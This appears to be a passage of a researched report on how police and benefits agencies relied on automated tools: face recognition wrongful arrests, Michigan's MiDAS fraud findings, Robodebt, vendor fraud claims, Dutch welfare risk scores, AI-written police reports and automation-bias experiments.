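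The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face recognition system, denies that it failed to train officers. It says its training is "unequivocally clear" that the system is only an investigative tool and that results are "never 'matches'". It blames the Jacksonville Beach officer for treating a photograph on a list of candidates as enough for an arrest. If that account is right, the sheriff's office had warned officers, and this one ignored the warning or never received it. The lawsuit also accuses the officer's own department of failing to train him.

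Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, spent about six months in jail after a false match by police in Fargo, North Dakota. She sued in September 2026. Her complaint alleges that police treated the search result as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without any corroborating evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). Techdirt uses her case to illustrate the danger of low match thresholds, which return more lookalikes. But a lookalike is arrested only if someone treats that person as the culprit. The alleged failure to look for other evidence would be equally consistent with trust in the software, pressure to close a case or carelessness.

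Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested a man after a casino's security system produced a false facial recognition match. Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, describes training as the central issue in the man's lawsuit against the police. The department had not chosen the software, so any vendor claims about it would most likely have reached the officer through the casino's staff. Training matters because an officer who has never learned how a face search works has no good way to judge whether a security guard's confidence in the result is justified.

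Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective, Ryan Kilmer. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

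Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity for now. This doctrine protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to think Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. But the ruling only lets the case continue. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he relied on the match alone.

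According to the complaint, Florence's own policy allowed officers to use face recognition only for leads. If Kilmer knew the policy, his department had told him not to treat a match as an identification, and any vendor's claim would have had to outweigh that instruction. But a policy like this requires a detective to look for other evidence without giving him the error rate for matches, so he may regard the extra check as a formality.

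### Did a sales claim reach the arresting officer?

Clearview's records show that its claims reached police officers, but not that those claims led to a wrongful arrest. In August 2019, an officer in Alameda, California, warned the company's co-founder, Richard Schwartz, that the department would struggle to get approval for a contract. Schwartz replied that the product was "super-accurate and 100% unbiased". Alameda banned face recognition in December 2019, but BuzzFeed News found that its officers kept using Clearview until at least February 2020. Schwartz's claim came before this continued use, but the officers may have kept the app because it was free and easy to use, or because it had helped them in earlier cases.

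Police can also pick up vendors' claims in training. An instructor at a counterdrug school in Washington state added Clearview, without permission, to a course for police. His students could have picked up the company's view of its product without seeing an advertisement.

Arrest records are better evidence that police relied on facial recognition than of why they did. According to Lazzaro, a Washington Post investigation found that 15 police departments had arrested people after a face search without other evidence. Of eight people wrongfully arrested, seven were Black. Police had failed to check alibis in six of the eight cases and had ignored suspects' physical characteristics in three. Haste could explain the unchecked alibis, but it does less to explain why officers called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified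 the culprit. Those officers trusted the search more than its demonstrated reliability warranted, but it is unclear from their words whether their confidence came from a vendor, a colleague or the striking resemblance between two photographs.

A murder case in Cleveland suggests a cause other than vendors' accuracy claims. Clearview's search results carried a disclaimer that they could not provide a reliable identification. According to the ACLU of Ohio, police still used them to focus on a man named Tolbert and did not tell the judge about the face search when applying for a warrant to search his home. The trial judge threw out the evidence from the home, and prosecutors appealed. If the officers read the disclaimer, they knew about the software's limits. They may have trusted the match anyway, or they may have left it out of the application because they wanted a warrant and expected the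 judge to question it.

Secrecy also makes a vendor's influence harder to trace. In 2019 an officer in Springfield, Illinois, asked an officer in Gainesville, Florida, whether to name Clearview in police reports. The Gainesville officer suggested writing "through the use of investigative techniques" instead. That wording hides both the search and what the officer believed about it.

The lawsuits by Lipps, Dillon and Osorio could provide better evidence, because their lawyers can demand training materials and emails, and can question officers under oath. To show that a vendor's claim contributed to an arrest, the lawyers would need evidence that the officer heard the claim before the search and skipped a check because of it.

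## What went wrong when benefits agencies automated fraud detection?

In the arrests above, an officer still had to decide to act on a match, but Michigan's unemployment agency let its computer system act alone. From October 2013 to August 2015, the system could accuse people of fraud, fine them and take their tax refunds without any employee looking at the case. The agency later reversed 85% of the fraud findings made this way. Companies helped to plan and build the system, but the agency controlled the rules, overlooked warnings about them and collected the fines.

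Benefits agencies use two main kinds of fraud detection software. Rule-based matching compares records and applies human-written rules, such as opening a case when an employer reports wages that a claimant did not. Learned risk scoring uses a model that rates each person using patterns found in past cases. A bad rule repeats the same mistake in every case it covers, but anyone who can read the rule can spot it. Finding a fault in a learned score usually requires access to the model and its data, and a lot of work. Michigan's system and Australia's Robodebt used rules, while Rotterdam and Amsterdam used learned scores.

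### How a mismatch became a fraud finding in Michigan

Michigan had pressing reasons to look for fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the state's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and that by 2010 its unemployment insurance agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency's mainframe was 30 years old. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette) reports that the agency wanted the replacement to eliminate more than 400 jobs, about a third of its staff. The new system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost about $44 million and went live in October 2013.

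Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS worked in a December 2020 ruling, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with their employers'. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic notices and 14 if they used paper. If they did not answer in time, MiDAS recorded that they had knowingly lied or hidden information. Some of the answer options also led to a finding of intentional fraud, even when the claimant denied any intent. Lawson called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and noted that it had no way to determine intent.

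Claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding. If they did not, MiDAS billed them for the overpayment, interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. It could then intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

Failing to answer a questionnaire is weak evidence of fraud, since many people had stopped claiming benefits by the time it came. Patti Jo Cahoo last collected benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not replied. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading its letters, but she did so because she was no longer seeking benefits.

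Some of the mismatches were also false. Employers report wages by the quarter and claimants report them by the week, so the agency averaged each quarter's wages across its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. Averaging gives her wages of $600 in every week, so she seems to have hidden income in the seven weeks when she earned nothing.

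MiDAS could also miss evidence that the agency already had. A Detroit Free Press investigation obtained records pointing to a faulty transfer of data from the old mainframe, which the agency would not confirm or deny (*Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, republished by Government Technology). Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, had correctly reported that he quit his job, but the agency still accused him of fraud. Another man's faxed form went into a filing system that MiDAS could not read.

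### What the vendors promised and advised

Three companies worked on Michigan's fraud detection. FAST Enterprises, a software company, signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its commercial product GenTax, configure "almost all aspects of" MiDAS and train staff to use it. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, helped write the request for proposals, advised on fraud detection and managed the project. SAS, an analytics company, supplied a separate system for finding fraud across state departments.

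FAST's clearest recorded promise was about legal compliance, not accuracy. The company described its product as "designed to function in compliance with all applicable law, rules, and regulations", according to a second ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from March 2021. The US Department of Labor later concluded that the automatic fraud findings broke federal regulations. The promise may have reassured the agency, but the rulings cite no official who skipped a legal check because of it. One agency witness said the legal department reviewed the forms before managers approved them.

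The request for proposals, which relied on CSG's expertise, specified a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". But CSG separately advised that an examiner should review the computer's recommended decision. It also advised that questionnaires should state the accusation and the money at stake, but the agency rejected this clearer wording. The agency did adopt CSG's recommendation to average earnings when the employer had not replied and the claimant gave no credible figures. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

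Michigan officials expected SAS's software to catch improper claims before the state paid them, and so avoid costly attempts to recover the money later (*Michigan turns to analytics to stop fraud, waste and abuse*, Route Fifty, 2013). On its website, SAS still promises faster fraud detection "without jeopardizing legitimate payments to individuals". The court rulings attribute the automatic fraud findings to the agency's own decision rules, which FAST coded, so Michigan's error rate does not measure the accuracy of SAS's analytics.

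FAST and CSG both argued the agency was responsible, and some evidence supports them. The official who led the project testified that the agency alone controlled the rules. FAST also said the agency had treated unanswered questionnaires as fraud before the company became involved. If so, MiDAS did not introduce the practice, although it applied it much faster and to cases dating back to 2007.

### How staff review disappeared

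Under the old system, fraud decisions required human discretion. In MiDAS, staff could still do most of the steps, but the software could complete them too, usually at night. The word "batch" in a file meant that the computer had changed the case's status. The agency's witness attributed the fraud findings in one claimant's case to an examiner, but "batch" appeared in the file beside changes made seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

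Staff applied the same rules as the computer, so their decisions were not necessarily independent of it. Those rules required examiners to find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. CSG's proposed review would have given examiners more freedom, but they would have needed a manager's approval only to disagree with the computer, which would have made agreeing easier.

Warnings came early. In April 2014 an administrative law judge attributed the finding against Kester to "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", and other judges reached similar conclusions that summer. Stephen Geskey, the agency's head of policy, testified that he had recommended against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody acted on his advice. In its 2014 progress reports, CSG mostly praised gains in efficiency but also mentioned trouble with converted records. Faster processing does not mean more accurate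 decisions, but a manager could still read those reports as good news.

The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that apart from an occasional "hiccup", MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". She turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, she still disagreed with the Department of Labor and maintained that federal rules did not forbid automatic findings.

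Her testimony suggests that she trusted the system more than its demonstrated reliability warranted, but the agency also had a financial reason to keep it running. Suspected fraud rose fivefold under MiDAS, and Charette reports that the agency's income from fraud cases and penalties grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. Anyone who assumed the findings were right would have seen those figures as a success.

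### What the 93% error rate measured

Michigan's first review covered 22,427 fraud findings made by its MiDAS computer system and overturned 20,965 of them, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). That percentage became the best-known fact about MiDAS, but the full review produced lower percentages (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

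| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |
| All | 62,784 | about 70% | about 30% |

These figures are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims, so the computer's precision was about 15%. The invented fraud detector in the first section happens to have the same precision, but it only flagged people for a closer look, whereas MiDAS imposed a penalty.

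Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. According to the state, most of the reversed cases involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The software had often correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud, which in Michigan brought the fourfold penalty.

The agency also reversed some cases because it could not prove them. In a partial count of the cases that involved staff, 72% of the reversals were due to averaged wages, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). After the Department of Labor disallowed averaging, the agency dropped these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some of these claimants may have hidden earnings, but the agency had accused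 them without evidence that could show it.

Putting a person in the process was not enough to prevent frequent errors, since the reversal rate for investigated cases was still 44%. That rate was lower than for cases without an investigator, but this does not establish that investigators halved the errors, because MiDAS may have sent them different kinds of cases.

### The lawsuits and the settlements

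Michigan settled a first federal lawsuit in early 2017 and agreed to suspend collection and review the fraud findings. It later announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. State law now bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy.

Refunds did not cover lost homes, bankruptcies or ruined credit. Claimants sought compensation for those in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action that began in 2015 and reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. The state agreed to pay $20 million in 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The agency had initially estimated that MiDAS affected more than 40,000 people, but MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) notes that the state's supreme court had limited who could recover money.

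Cahoo and other claimants sued the vendors as well as agency managers. FAST argued that it had only supplied software under a contract, and CSG said it had no power over policy. Lawson ruled in 2021 that a jury could find both companies partly responsible, although he thought FAST's argument was stronger. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2022), he added that both had worked so closely with the state that claimants could sue them for violating constitutional rights, which normally bind only governments. The companies' employees had used state email addresses and worked alongside agency staff.

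In 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the managers, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, because the remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, published by FindLaw). The contractors settled in January 2024, so no jury decided how much of the harm they were responsible for (Muyskens, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, 2024).

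Michigan remained dependent on vendors. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that an "aging system and vendor dependence" had made it harder to change its software. The agency has hired the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS for $78 million.

### Robodebt made the same mistake without a salesman

Australia's government also averaged wages, but over a year instead of a quarter. From 2015 its welfare agency compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the agency divided the annual figure evenly across the fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 over the summer and nothing the rest of the year would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, and could receive a bill for benefits they were paid while out of work.

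This scheme, known as Robodebt, was the government's own idea. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

An agency can therefore rely on an invalid method without any vendor overstating its accuracy. It is less certain whether Robodebt's officials believed averaging was valid. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method did not comply with the law, and ministers wanted the savings. Some officials may have trusted the calculation, and others may have stopped asking whether it was right. Charette reports that the government still insisted the system worked as intended after more than 20% of notices had proved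 to be wrong or to greatly overstate the debt.

### Sales claims during the pandemic

The coronavirus pandemic brought a wave of real unemployment fraud. Michigan had earlier accused too many people of fraud, but during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan, it removed fraud controls from MiDAS and paid billions of dollars to criminals. Vendors offered to help states in this position, which wanted help quickly.

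California used software from Pondera, a company that Thomson Reuters had bought in 2020. The software, which became Fraud Detect, checks claims against other records and rates how suspicious they look. Around the end of 2020, California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that the software had flagged. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office reported in 2022 that about 600,000 of them, or 55%, were later confirmed as legitimate. At most 45% of the flagged claims were therefore fraudulent, and the true share was probably lower, because some honest people would have failed to send in the documents that the state demanded.

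In 2024 EPIC, the advocacy group that had compiled state AI contracts, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Thomson Reuters over Fraud Detect. Citing California's results, it alleged that the company's practices were unfair and deceptive. Thomson Reuters could fairly answer that a flag is only a reason to check a claim, and that California chose to stop payments before checking. With so much money leaving the state, officials might have made that choice even if they had known that most of the flags were wrong.

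ID.me, which verifies identities online by comparing applicants' photos of their faces and identity documents, made a claim about the scale of unemployment fraud rather than the quality of its product. In June 2021 its chief executive, Blake Hall, told Axios that the United States had lost more than $400 billion to fraudulent unemployment claims, and that as much as half of all the unemployment money might have been stolen. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, later estimated the loss at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid.

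Overestimating fraud makes any fraud detector look better, because the share of flags that are correct rises with the share of claims that are fraudulent. An agency that believed half of its claims were fraudulent would expect about 95% of the hypothetical detector's flags to be correct. If the true share were 13%, only about 73% would be.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives concluded in November 2022 that ID.me had made "baseless claims" about pandemic fraud, apparently to increase demand for its services, and had overstated its capacity to the Internal Revenue Service. ID.me has defended its record by pointing to five states that credited it with helping to prevent $210 billion in fraud. That figure is hard to verify because an honest person who gives up on an identity check can look the same as a thief who does. Hall's estimate came too late to explain many of the purchases.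 California, for example, had started using ID.me in 2020. At most, the estimate could have helped ID.me keep those customers and win new ones.

### Rotterdam's risk score and Amsterdam's test

From 2017, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning risk score to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Accenture, a consulting firm, helped build the model and praised its "sophisticated data-driven approach" as an example to other cities, according to a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center. Like PredPol's testimonials, this praise was aimed at future buyers. It also contained no measurable claim about how well the model worked, since a sophisticated model can still perform poorly.

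Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, worked with WIRED to obtain a model used to detect benefits fraud, along with its training data. They examined how the model's 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, affected people's scores. The reporters found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender, and experts they consulted judged it little better than choosing people at random. Officials investigating the people it flagged could ask for bank statements or visit their homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Some people lost their benefits over small errors in their paperwork.

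Welfare fraud records, like crime records, reflect where officials have looked. If a city investigated some groups more closely than others, a model trained on its records may treat membership in those groups as a sign of fraud.

Accenture and Rotterdam share responsibility for the result. Rotterdam took over development in 2018, so the reporters' findings do not show how Accenture's original version performed. The city suspended the model in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of its data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether it had flagged them. The city also gave reporters far more information than most governments would, though officials sent key parts of it by accident, as Feathers recounts in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023).

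Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a machine-learning model that would select welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw investigated the project in 2025. The city used only 15 characteristics and left out others, such as nationality and gender. When tests showed that the first version wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often, developers adjusted the training data, and the gap on old cases shrank.

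Amsterdam then ran the model on new applications for about three months in 2023. The model was biased again, this time more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped the project that November.

The pilot revealed problems that tests on old cases had missed. It also mattered that the city had compared the model with its own caseworkers and was prepared to accept the result. Amsterdam had developed Smart Check largely itself, so it could see how the model worked, was not tied to a long contract and did not need a vendor's permission to publish a bad result. A city that buys a finished product may have none of these advantages.

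### Paying vendors by the savings they find

A vendor whose income depends on the savings it finds has a reason to flag more people. A company that keeps 10% of every payment it stops earns as much from stopping an honest claim as from stopping a fraudulent one, unless it must refund the fee when the agency reverses the decision. If an agency stopped every claim the hypothetical detector flagged, and all claims were worth the same, 85% of the company's fees would come from stopping honest claims.

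In January 2026, Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, introduced the WISeR model in six states to reduce fraud, waste and unnecessary treatment. Technology companies use AI to help review whether Medicare should cover certain procedures, and they receive a share of the spending their reviews prevent. Medicare adjusts the payments for the quality of the reviews, and only a licensed clinician may refuse coverage.

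Those safeguards address weaknesses in Michigan's system, but their value depends on how often clinicians overrule the software and whether patients appeal. Medicare saves money when a patient gives up on a treatment after a wrongful refusal, and its total savings will look the same as if the treatment had been unnecessary. To distinguish wrongful refusals from correct ones, Medicare would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed.

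## How good is the evidence behind generative AI tools sold to police?

Officials can question a fraud flag or a face match, but generative AI tools write the official's own account of what happened. The best-known one for police is Draft One, which Axon, the maker of Tasers and body cameras, launched in April 2024. Axon markets it mainly as a way to save time, but the first randomised trial found no time saving. Studies of the quality of its reports relied on readers' ratings.

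Mistakes in AI-assisted police reports matter because the report is often the only official record of an incident. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) notes that police reports influence decisions about probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains.

### How a recording becomes a report

Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera. The officer adds a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested. The software then sends the transcript, these details and Axon's hidden instructions to a large language model, which writes a draft of the police report.

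The model builds the draft by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an episode of the podcast Just Science, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer explained that a model may write "blue" because it gives that word a 51% chance of being right. The sentence reads just as well if the word is wrong.

Errors can start in the recording or in the model. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and report-writing software stated that an officer had turned into a frog. Plausible errors are more dangerous. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, found that Draft One had placed an officer at a scene where he had not been, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. In September 2024, the prosecutors stopped accepting narratives written with AI.

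Axon told the Associated Press (2024) that it had turned down the model's "creativity dial". Turning it down makes the model less likely to choose improbable words, but it can't correct a bad transcript. Even a better model can't describe a suspect's shaking hands from the transcript if nobody mentioned them aloud.

### How much time does Draft One save?

Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said that Draft One could "potentially free up 25% of an officer's time", according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). Axon also claims on its website that the product halves the time needed to write a report, as Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026) noted. Both claims can be true only for officers who spend half their working day on reports. Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting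 Tool* (2024) reported Axon's claim at launch of a saving of about an hour a day, which is 12.5% of an eight-hour shift.

The company's other figures for time saved also vary. Its 2024 press release quoted a Colorado officer who put the saving at 82%, but a year later Axon (2025) quoted police in Fort Collins, Colorado, who put it at 67%. Axon (2025) also said that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over more than 100,000 reports, or up to 22 minutes each. That total appears to come from a survey of users. In a 90-day trial cited on the same page, reports written by hand took only 24.6 minutes on average, and Draft One saved about 15 of those minutes, or 61%.

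Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, randomly assigned 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, either to use Draft One or to write reports as usual. They registered their method in advance and measured how many minutes passed between an officer opening and submitting each of 755 reports.

| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% confidence interval |
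|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 min | −30 min | −107 to +48 |
| All but the longest 5% | 47 min | +3 min | −4 to +10 |
| Under four hours | 51 min | +2 min | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour | 30 min | +0.4 min | −3 to +4 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The first row's estimate is imprecise because a few reports took extremely long, so on its own it cannot rule out a large saving. The other rows are more precise, but they leave out reports based on how long they took, which the tool itself might have affected. A further analysis kept every report and used the logarithm of the time, which reduces the influence of the longest times. Its interval runs from about 20% faster to 20% slower, which is hard to reconcile with Axon's claim that the time falls by half.

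Draft One could still have sped up part of the work. The tool writes only the narrative, and officers also have to enter details of every person and piece of evidence. If the narrative took a quarter of the total time, writing it 82% faster would cut the total by about 20%, which this trial could have missed. The trial also covered only one department, where many officers may already have been using templates, and one of the trial's authors worked there.

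Officers who used Draft One in the trial were no faster as a group. Yet Ian Adams, the lead author, told Just Science that about half of them said it had saved them time. Some may have been right, since the tool could have sped up some officers and slowed others down. But surveys of satisfied users are weak evidence of time saved.

Later experience has mostly been disappointing too. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after three months, and their deputy chief said reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers tested Form One, a newer Axon product that fills in the fields of a form. One officer wrote that, because of errors, a 30-second form now took three minutes. Axon replied that Lafayette had "early access", implying that the finished product would be better.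 A sergeant in Heber City, by contrast, says AI saves him six to eight hours a week.

Manchester's trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and leave officers less to correct, so the 2024 result doesn't measure how today's product performs. But Axon's 82% figure came from the same period as the trial, and later improvements in the models don't make that figure accurate. Axon could repeat the trial with the current version to test whether it saves time.

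Manchester decided not to buy Draft One, which would have cost about 11% of the department's budget after staff pay. Other agencies may find it harder to run such a test. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*, roughly three-quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and so very few technical staff.

### Faster reports are not necessarily accurate

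Even proof that these tools save time would not show that their reports are accurate. Speed and accuracy can conflict, because the quickest way to finish an AI draft is to sign it without checking it. An officer who spends 20 minutes writing a narrative might need longer than that to check an AI draft against a 30-minute recording.

Axon commissioned a study in which experts scored narratives for completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence, but were not asked to rate accuracy (Axon, 2024). The experts did not know which narratives came from Draft One. According to Axon's *Draft One*, a summary of the results, the AI-assisted narratives did better on terminology and coherence and about the same on the rest. Those gains don't show that the narratives were more accurate, because a false report can be coherent and use the right terms.

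In a later experiment, Adams and other researchers gave 80 reports from the Manchester trial to 92 police supervisors, again without telling them which were AI-assisted. The supervisors rated the 20 AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy. According to an ACLU summary, the difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Supervisors approved about 22% of each kind.

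This is modest evidence against the tool. The accuracy result (*p* = 0.038) was one of several comparisons and would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The ratings also measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, which may differ from how many false statements the reports contained. A better test would compare the drafts with the footage and count errors and important omissions before and after officers edited them.

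### What officers check and what records remain

Axon built several checks into Draft One. It leaves gaps for officers to fill in and can insert deliberate errors for them to find. Officers must then confirm that they have reviewed the draft and made it match what they remember. Departments can change some of these settings, and a Mother Jones investigation found that many did not disclose their use of AI, according to Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025).

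An officer's memory may not be an independent check on an AI-generated report. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident and tested how an AI-generated report affected their memory of it. In a conference abstract, Spearing and colleagues say that errors in such reports can distort memory, and that actively reviewing the report only partly protects people. The participants had only read about the incident, so officers who were at the scene might resist the errors better.

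When EFF investigated Axon's Draft One in 2025, officers copied the finished text into their reports, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. If a report contained a false statement, no record showed whether it came from the officer or the software. Axon says the product includes "mandatory human decision-making at crucial points", according to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. But without the draft, a department cannot check how carefully its officers made those decisions.

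### New laws and sceptical courts

California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, requires a disclosure on every page of a police report written with AI and the officer's signed confirmation that the facts are correct. Agencies must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, along with a record of who used the tool and which recordings it drew on. A defence lawyer can then ask to compare the draft with the final version. Utah requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report for accuracy. Neither state's rules set a maximum error rate or require vendors to prove the time savings they claim.

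Local rules can apply before police buy an AI tool. A paper on the City of Berkeley's website (2026) concludes that report-writing AI counts as surveillance technology under the city's ordinance, so the council must assess it before police can use it.

Disclosing the use of AI was not enough to satisfy a court in Arizona. In November 2026 Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, released a man whom a state trooper had arrested for drunk driving. The trooper's report disclosed "assistance from Truleo AI", a rival to Draft One, and said that the content reflected the officer's own observations. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), Fenzel said he could not determine probable cause because he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations. The department requires troopers to check each draft against the footage, but the disclaimer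 did not show that this trooper had done so. Prosecutors can still pursue the case.

In a second case that month, Fenzel gave limited weight to a report written with Draft One. He also found no probable cause for the most serious charge, but on the ordinary ground that the narrative did not establish that the alleged victim had reason to fear imminent injury.

The county's prosecutors have suggested new wording for disclosures. Their template, quoted in The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026), says that AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for matters such as grammar and formatting. This wording would suit an officer who used AI to tidy typed notes, but it poorly describes Draft One, which selects facts from a transcript and writes the first account of them.

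Police use of generative AI is still spreading. *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* (Jones, 2026) describes a small but growing number of Michigan departments using it, attracted by promises of efficiency. Milwaukee's police have written rules for generative AI but had not begun using it by September, according to *Milwaukee Police Department considers use of generative AI* (Blake, 2026).

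### A football match that never took place

Police can also rely on false AI output without buying a product made for police work. In October 2025 a safety group in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's risk assessment cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never happened.

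The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told members of Parliament that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026 he wrote to them to correct this, saying that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. In a review for the government, the chief inspector of constabulary, Andy Cooke, found other inaccuracies in the force's evidence, including exaggerated accounts of disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the assessment. Guildford retired that month.

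The official account does not attribute the error to a sales claim. Someone used a general tool to research a public safety question, and the force did not check the answer against a fixture list. Staff who already favoured a ban had less reason to doubt a result that supported it. Microsoft's wider promotion of Copilot may have made the tool seem suitable for research, but no published finding shows that this promotion influenced the user. Guildford's first answer to Parliament shows that a chief constable may not know which AI tools his staff are using, and a force cannot test a tool for a task if it does not know that staff are using it for that task.

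## Do officials defer to automated advice, and can human review catch its errors?

Nobody in Birmingham checked Copilot's answer against a fixture list, yet vendors and agencies often present human review as the safeguard against a system's mistakes. Axon cites its "mandatory" human decisions, and police departments say that a face match is only a lead. Both assurances depend on the operator noticing when the system is wrong.

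The evidence that officials can catch errors in automated advice is mixed. In flight simulators, students and pilots often followed a computer even when their other instruments contradicted it. Officials deciding cases in their own field seem to defer less, but they trust advice more when it fits what they already think, and they catch some kinds of error much better than others. Review seems to work best when the official knows the job, has time to think and can see information that the system did not use.

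### The flight simulator experiments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed one button when they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed others when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said that the map and gauges were always right.

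The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly. It gave no advice on six events, which tested for omission errors, and gave a wrong instruction on six more, which tested for commission errors.

| What the aid did | Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
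| All | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

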